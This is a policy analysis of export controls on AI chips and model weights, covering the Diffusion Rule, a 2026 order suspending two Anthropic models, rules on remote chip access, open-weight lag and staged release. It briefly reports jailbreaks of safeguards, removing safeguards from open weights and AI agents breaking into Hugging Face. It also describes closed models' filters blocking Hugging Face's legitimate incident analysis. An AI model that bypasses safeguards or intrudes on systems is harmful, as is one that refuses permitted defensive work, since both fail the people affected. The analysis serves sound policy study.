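The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use something. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items and decides which destinations require a licence for each. AI chips are on the list because of their speed, which the bureau measures as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers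 it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest category starts.

The controls also apply to items abroad. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence to go to a third country.

End-use rules can apply to items that are not on the list. A seller who knows that a customer wants ordinary laboratory equipment for a biological weapon needs a licence to export it. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular transaction now requires a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

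Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but someone on a student visa is. A start-up could therefore break the law by showing controlled designs to one of its own employees.

The regulations generally do not cover published information. A researcher may need a licence to email an unpublished design to a colleague in Beijing, but not to post the same design on a public website. This exclusion protects open science and free expression. It also means that a team can usually free a model's weights from export controls by publishing them.

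### Centrifuges and encryption

Two older cases show how differently export controls work on goods and on information. The first is the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan then bought what it needed from European firms, often through front companies.

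Regulators were repeatedly late. Some parts were not on any control list, and some sellers did not ask what the parts were for. In 1978, a member of the British parliament drew attention to the sale of inverters, devices that control the speed of a centrifuge's motor. Britain tightened its rules, but the first batch of inverters still reached Pakistan.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts aboard. The parts came from a Malaysian factory whose owner said it had not known their purpose. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that December without having built a bomb.

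Khan's career is usually described as a failure of export controls, and they did fail to stop Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But the tests came more than 20 years after his return, and controls probably account for some of the delay. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precisely made parts, so its builder has to keep buying them, and each purchase gives a seller or an intelligence agency another chance to notice the project.

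The second case is a piece of software, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. People outside the US soon had copies of PGP. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the controls did not apply to printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

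Export controls on encryption constrained large companies, which had the most to lose, more than they constrained a lone programmer committed to a cause. Through much of the 1990s, American firms sold foreigners deliberately weakened versions of their web browsers, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could download PGP.

AI resembles both cases. A team that wants to train a large model needs many chips, which are physical goods from a few manufacturers, while a team that wants to alter an existing model needs a file. The comparison with PGP is weaker for closed models, whose weights are kept secret, because Zimmermann wanted his program to spread and most companies with a valuable closed model want to protect it.

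### Whether weights are speech

Disputes over encryption controls also led to the main American court rulings on whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. It held that programmers can use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication because they gave officials too much discretion.

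The ruling ceased to be precedent when the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. That same year, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the government could still justify restricting it.

A developer who publishes weights could argue that they are information too, and that a licence requirement would stop publication before any harm had occurred, a kind of restraint that American courts are especially suspicious of. The best reply is that people don't read weights. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that programmers use source code to communicate with each other, and they did not extend their ruling to object code, the form that a machine runs. Weights are billions of numbers, and look more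 like object code. In a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs, a third appeals court accepted that code was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code did.

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Even if they are, a narrow restriction on a model that could help kill thousands of people might survive a First Amendment challenge, but a broad ban on publishing large models would be much harder to defend. The First Amendment does not bind other governments, but a team could publish from the country with the weakest rules.

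The exclusion for published information has already narrowed once. Since 2020, the regulations have kept certain computer files for 3D-printing guns subject to export controls even when someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could try the same approach with model weights, but would then have to defend it in court.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department avoided that dispute when it first put weights on the control list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The bureau would normally refuse a licence, except for the United States and 18 allies, where many companies could receive weights without one if they met security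 conditions.

The bureau gave two reasons for being so strict. Anyone can copy and send weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak could spread around the world. And a terrorist group that obtained the weights could use all of the model's capabilities permanently. In this reasoning, the bureau treated small groups mainly as potential thieves of weights or buyers of stolen ones.

The bureau thought controls would be useless for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because such models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers could supply them. Almost every model that a small team could afford to train falls below that threshold.

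The rule exempted published weights, whatever the model's size. The bureau said it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Its examples included small research groups that study model safety and small firms that build translation tools. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that people would have little reason to steal a model when they could download a better one. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone released a better open-weight model.

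The rule explicitly covered fine-tuning, letting a team add at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to a published model without coming under control. That is about 400 times what the five-person company used to make its hacking model. Using all of it would cost $38 million to $50 million at October 2026 prices, more than a small team has. The rule also placed no new restrictions on access to hosted models.

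The Diffusion Rule's controls on chips drew more opposition. They required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies and small orders, and limited how many chips most other countries could receive. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, disputed the government's claim that it was addressing only the starkest risks, saying the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of their use. The association's members stood to lose sales, but the rule's text clearly shows that the licence requirement was broad.

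The exception for small orders would have suited a small team well. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it allowed a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Trump administration said in May 2025, two days before the main duties would have begun, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as part of the rule on rented chips described below. The rescission removed the listing for model weights without replacing it.

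### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By then, the Commerce Department had tried to control two models without listing them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person in any country could have access to them, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

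The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the method had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* gives an account between these two, in which the model flagged flaws in code and in one case showed how to exploit one.

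Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm says that using a rule about particular countries to require licences for all foreigners worldwide is unprecedented.

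Critics also doubted that using a hosted model is an export at all, since the weights never leave the provider's servers. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

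Commerce could reply that access to a model is an export because a customer can extract the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export.

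Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought the order had a plausible legal framework. He distinguished three things it might control: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs and any use of the model. The weights fit the law best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not its customers. Some outputs might count as controlled technology, for instance if they gave someone the information to carry out a cyberattack. Banning all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such outputs, which was the point in dispute.

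The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, among other commitments. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the decision followed a new assessment of diversion risk. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

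A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The order's withdrawal left little for a court to block, so that question may stay unresolved until the government issues a similar order.

The episode showed how effectively access to a hosted model can be controlled. One letter to one company cut off every customer the same evening, including any team building agents on Fable 5 and everyone using the models to fix software. But a determined team could have moved to another model within the day, perhaps one that could find the same flaws.

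The Commerce Department could also send a letter to a team that held its own weights, if it knew that the team and the model existed. The letter could forbid the team to share the model with foreigners, but not to run it domestically. Anthropic obeyed at once because it is a large company with a business to protect, whereas a malicious team might ignore the order. If the team had already published the weights, neither it nor the government could control the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also stresses this limit.

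The government has other ways of influencing large developers. At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe reports that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default. Such an arrangement keeps a new model away from small teams for a while, but it gives the government no way to distinguish a dangerous team from a harmless one it doesn't know about.

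### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country. The Commerce Department tried to close this route with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026. The rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November (National Law Review, 2026).

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company based in Macau or in any of 22 listed countries. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that share work count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains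 that the rule also applies when the data centre's direct customer trains or provides a model for a covered company.

The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Under the training-run formula, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, that many chips perform:

750 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

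This is over seven times as much as the 100-chip run and about twice what it took to train the largest version of ESM3, the protein model. Renting the chips would cost between $4.4 million and $5.7 million at October prices. The threshold also limits computing power at any one time, not the total over a year. A company that kept 750 chips busy for 12 months would get about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold for the strictest duties. A small team from a listed country could therefore do almost anything it could afford without triggering the new control.

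| Hypothetical team | Does the November rule require a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five Americans renting 64 H100s in Texas | No | No chips go abroad |
| A French start-up renting 1,000 in Norway for its own work | No | France is not a listed country |
| A Chinese start-up renting 64 in Norway | No | It uses about a twelfth of the threshold |
| A Chinese start-up renting 1,000 in Norway | Yes | It exceeds the threshold |
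| A Singaporean start-up importing 64 | Yes | Singapore now needs a licence for advanced chips |

The last row comes from a separate part of the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers these countries more likely than most to be used for diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The start-up could avoid the requirement by renting chips already in the country. Older controls still apply, including one on data centres that devote more than half of their computing power to a single company from a listed country.

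The customer checks are the part of the rules most relevant to small teams. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the bureau treats the exporter as knowing of a violation. A data centre that starts serving a listed company after receiving the chips needs permission too. One that was already serving such a company above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence. Sellers of category 3 radioactive material, by contrast, can still rely on a copy of the buyer's licence.

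In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chip sales to China. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, one condition was that the buyer screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The checks cover who the customer is and where its parent company is based, but not what the model is for. A French team with a dangerous project and a clean ownership record would pass. Still, a data centre operator that already has to identify its customers could check other things with little extra work, such as whether they have an approval that another law requires. The November rule creates part of the mechanism that China's ethics measures lack, though for a different purpose.

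The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had long advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, but the Act has not become law. A data centre abroad could therefore challenge the rule on much the same grounds that critics raised against the June letter. But the rule attaches its requirement to physical chips, which are plainly subject to the regulations.

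### Diversion, cost and delay

Despite export controls, chips reach buyers who should not have them. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Diffusion Rule cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

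The Vanguard USA, relying on TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the November rule amid a scandal about an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. The US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. These claims are second-hand and unproven, and they do not show that Megaspeed diverted any chips or that Huang did anything wrong.

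Diversion on this scale matters for small teams because they need few chips. The five-person company's 64 chips fit in eight standard servers, which an investigator looking for thousands of smuggled chips could easily miss. Teams in most countries don't need to smuggle chips.

Defenders of export controls can accept all this and still argue that the controls are worthwhile. Smugglers charge for their risk, and their customers may get no repairs or support from the manufacturer. Libya paid Khan's network for years and never got a working weapon. Licences also create records of who bought what, which help investigators even when the sale was approved. The Diffusion Rule aimed only at delay. It would have kept approved data centres in many countries about a year behind the size needed to train the best models, partly to give developers time to find the dangers of each generation of models before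 it spread.

Higher prices constrain large projects more than small ones. Suppose controls doubled a team's computing costs. The cost of three weeks on 64 chips would rise from about $100,000 to $200,000, which would burden the five-person company but not stop it. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then cost between $38 million and $50 million, more than almost any small team could afford.

The barrier would then weaken as the compute needed for a given capability falls. A team limited to 750 chips for 90 days has less than a quarter of the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the team could match the capability of today's 10^25 FLOP models after about 16 months. If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model before then, the team could use that model immediately.

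## Open-weight models and the time that controls can buy

When a large developer publishes a model's weights, a small team gets a model it could never have afforded to build, and the developer gives up the control it would have by hosting the model itself.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives an example of how a developer can detect and respond to misuse while it still holds the weights. Anthropic discovered that people had used its hosted model, Claude, in ways that could help develop biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would probably never have found out.

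Developers train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards. A developer that later finds a weakness can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch to it. In a July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, therefore describes releasing a model with dangerous abilities as a lasting and irreversible risk.

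The same loss of control is partly why these models are useful. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level some months later. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines this lag precisely. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D and scores S on some test, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then:

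lag = D − T

For example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and scored 51 on an index of difficult tests. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were at GLM-5.2's level, not how long Z.ai will take to reach their current level.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. AISI's July analysis covers only hacking skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measures both.

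| Source and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the best | General | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
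| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) come from comparing release dates. CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber skills.

CAISI's method resembles the marking of an exam in which some questions are harder than others. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that:

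chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points so that every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

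The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of published maths problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 44% on an unpublished software engineering test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to published tests, and the questions can end up in its training data. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not select the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

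*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests more generally and found that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a poor hosting set-up can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled.

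The gap between open and closed models also depends on the length of the task. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from work suitable for a data analyst to work that usually needs ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers this result less reliable because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

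Newer open-weight models have done better on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 also failed to produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best American models did so for about 20.

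The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude, as a White House official alleged, those answers would have included little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. Filters on hosted models might then slow the spread of the skills that worry people most. But nobody has established how Moonshot trained K3, and CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which trailed the leading models by less in cyber skills than in general ability.

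Developers' own claims about the lag are unreliable. In August 2026, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of several cyber tests.

The evidence does not show a steady trend. AISI's latest estimate of the cyber lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The most capable closed models may also be harder to match than these averages suggest. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in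 August, puts that model at the level of early 2026, before the jumps. Defenders would still be unwise to count on a lag of much more than half a year.

A small team would not have to wait much longer for the price to fall. At the companies' advertised prices, one attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, versus $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

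### What governments can do before a release

A government could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights. Kimi K3 shows that there can be enough time for this. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes published their test findings on 23 July. The institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits, but they had no power to delay a Chinese company's release. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks, but it covers only closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

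A country can impose testing requirements on foreign developers that want to do business there. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. But a developer with no customers or staff in the country has much less to lose by ignoring the requirements, and once it posts a model's weights online, a team anywhere can use them.

Staged release gives defenders a head start. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, or only to selected organisations, and publishes the weights later. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August. A foreign government can encourage staged release, for instance by offering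 the developer a secure way to report flaws, but the developer decides how long to wait.

A ban on publishing models above a certain level of ability would be stricter. The developer's own government is best placed to enforce it, since it can fine the company or arrest its managers. An American ban would have to survive a First Amendment challenge and would not bind Chinese developers. The US government could threaten to cut off a foreign company's American chips, which might persuade it to keep its next model closed. This fits Khawam's view that export controls can still work at the right points before publication.

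Governments could also pressure the websites that host weights. This can work quickly against an American site, even if the developer is abroad. But Chinese sites host models too, and existing copies would survive, as they did with GPT-4chan. Having sites check new models before making them public would be more effective, although a site with a huge number of models could not test them all thoroughly.

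All of these measures are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. If four developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, the chance that at least one publishes is 59% (1 − 0.8^4). The lag therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build such a model. A rule that binds only American companies may achieve little while the best open-weight models come from China.

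### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that open-weight models carry risks, but argued that these models help more people find and fix security flaws. They also wrote that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a blog post days later. CBS News reports that he disagreed with the claim that open-weight models make it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones.

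The signatories could point to an example from the same month. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, and the models' providers could not tell whether they were helping a victim or an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

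Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, told The Next Web that this was overstated, and that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can. Hugging Face also had unusually skilled staff. Its experience is good evidence that defenders need models that will handle real attack code. A closed provider could meet that need by verifying defenders in advance and relaxing its filters only for them. But Hugging Face would still have had to get approval before the attack and send its data to another company.

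Other critics of restrictions worry about who would control AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government interference with innovation and liberty is currently a greater danger than the models themselves. Open-weight models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, and they make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. These are good reasons to leave most models unrestricted, but they are less persuasive for a model that could help a few people cause mass deaths, since a government that is too cautious can lift the restriction later.

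The American government's public complaints were mainly about copying. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government might impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Uren opposed an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, because American companies had good reasons to use them. But he expected the period of frequent, highly capable releases to end, because neither government would tolerate it for long.

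China's leaders have endorsed both openness and control. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, and then for AI to remain secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

By November, the balance had shifted somewhat towards control. Ding and Anderson report that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba then launched the newest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' hacking abilities before release.

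These companies may have acted because of the draft, to sell access, or because they were worried about misuse. They had some reason to worry. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, though this doesn't show that the hackers would have failed without it.

DeepSeek published its own policy in December. As Holod explains, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into three levels:

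- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open-weight models in the area concerned. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary checks.
- **L2:** the model equals or beats the best open-weight models but is behind the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may release it in stages.
- **L3:** the model equals or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show that there is a sufficient margin of safety, or else delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

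The policy is voluntary, but it requires a decision while that decision can still make a difference. Its weakness is that the levels are relative. If another company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. If every developer used the same levels, each release would make the next one easier to approve.

### Whether delay prevents harm

Most of these measures would delay the spread of an ability rather than stop it. The delay is useful if only a few people have the ability at first, it takes months to spread, and defenders use those months well.

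There is fairly good evidence that only a few organisations have access to new abilities in general models at first. AISI has found that the most capable cyber models have always been closed, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. The evidence is weaker for narrow scientific models, which a university or a small company may be the first to build. An ability can also go unnoticed until someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to better tools after its release, in which case there is no warning.

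The measured lags suggest that capabilities take months to spread, at least on average. But if someone stole a closed model's weights, the delay for that model could end immediately.

There is much less evidence that defenders use the time controls give them. To use it, they need access to a capable model, staff who can act on what they find with it, and customers who install the fixes. Fixes can also help attackers, because a fix published before users receive it shows where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's public code but had not yet sent them to users.

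A hypothetical example shows what a delay can achieve. A closed model learns to find and exploit a certain kind of flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. The program's maker has access to the closed model and takes two months to find the flaws and distribute a fix. The number of organisations still exposed then halves every month among 9,000 of them, and every six months among the other 1,000, such as hospitals with old equipment.

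When the open-weight model arrives, defenders have had four months to install the fix. The number of organisations still exposed is:

9,000 × (1/2)^4 + 1,000 × (1/2)^(4/6) ≈ 563 + 630 = 1,193

| Lag | Quick organisations exposed | Slow organisations exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 months | 2,250 | 794 | 3,044 |
| 6 months | 563 | 630 | 1,193 |
| 9 months | 70 | 445 | 516 |
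| 12 months | 9 | 315 | 324 |

A control that lengthened the lag from six months to nine would protect almost 700 more organisations. Extending it to twelve months would protect fewer than 200 more, because most of the organisations still exposed would be slow to install the fix. Distributing the fix a month earlier has the same effect as lengthening the lag by a month, and it doesn't depend on what developers in other countries do. Defenders would do worse than in the table if the program's maker could not get access to the closed model, or if attackers learned from the fix.

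In this example, the delay prevents some attacks permanently, because an organisation that has installed the fix no longer has the flaw. Biology offers fewer such fixes. Six months would be too short to build a vaccine stockpile against an unknown virus, and the American government has taken much longer than that to replace its rules on screening synthetic DNA. If defenders have nothing ready, the same delay only postpones the attack.

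### Adaptation, resilience and non-proliferation

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments should use the time before a dangerous AI ability spreads to prepare for it. A few rich companies develop the ability first, and it spreads as the cost of matching them falls. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She thinks that trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls.

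One objection is that nobody is responsible for using the buffer. A company may notice a new ability without telling the hospitals or water utilities that need to prepare, and those organisations may have no money to act on a warning. Another is that defenders cannot control how long the buffer lasts. If preparation takes three years and the lag is six months, defenders have to start before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner's approach is therefore most convincing where the defence is already known and quick to introduce, as it is for many software flaws.

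In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who opposed licensing in 2023, put more weight on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model contributed to it. They object to non-proliferation on much the same grounds as they did to licensing, and prefer to put defences where an attack arrives. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message without anyone knowing which model wrote it.

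Resilience works even against teams that no regulator has heard of. It also protects people from human attackers, so the money is not wasted if the AI threat is small. But it depends on harm being survivable and on people learning from early failures. A bank can absorb a thousand small frauds while it improves its filters, whereas a city hit by a pandemic would learn too late to avoid it. Preparing also takes time, so even a government that puts resilience first has a reason to want a longer lag.

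Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare the most dangerous AI abilities to the materials for weapons of mass destruction, which governments try to keep away from terrorists. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting weights from theft and building safeguards into models. Their case is strongest where attacking is easier than defending. An engineered virus could spread faster than doctors could respond, and operators of power stations and water systems may leave known software flaws unfixed for years.

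The main objection to the comparison with uranium is that uranium is scarce, while a file of model weights can be copied. Chip tracking would also do little about a team that rents only 64 chips.

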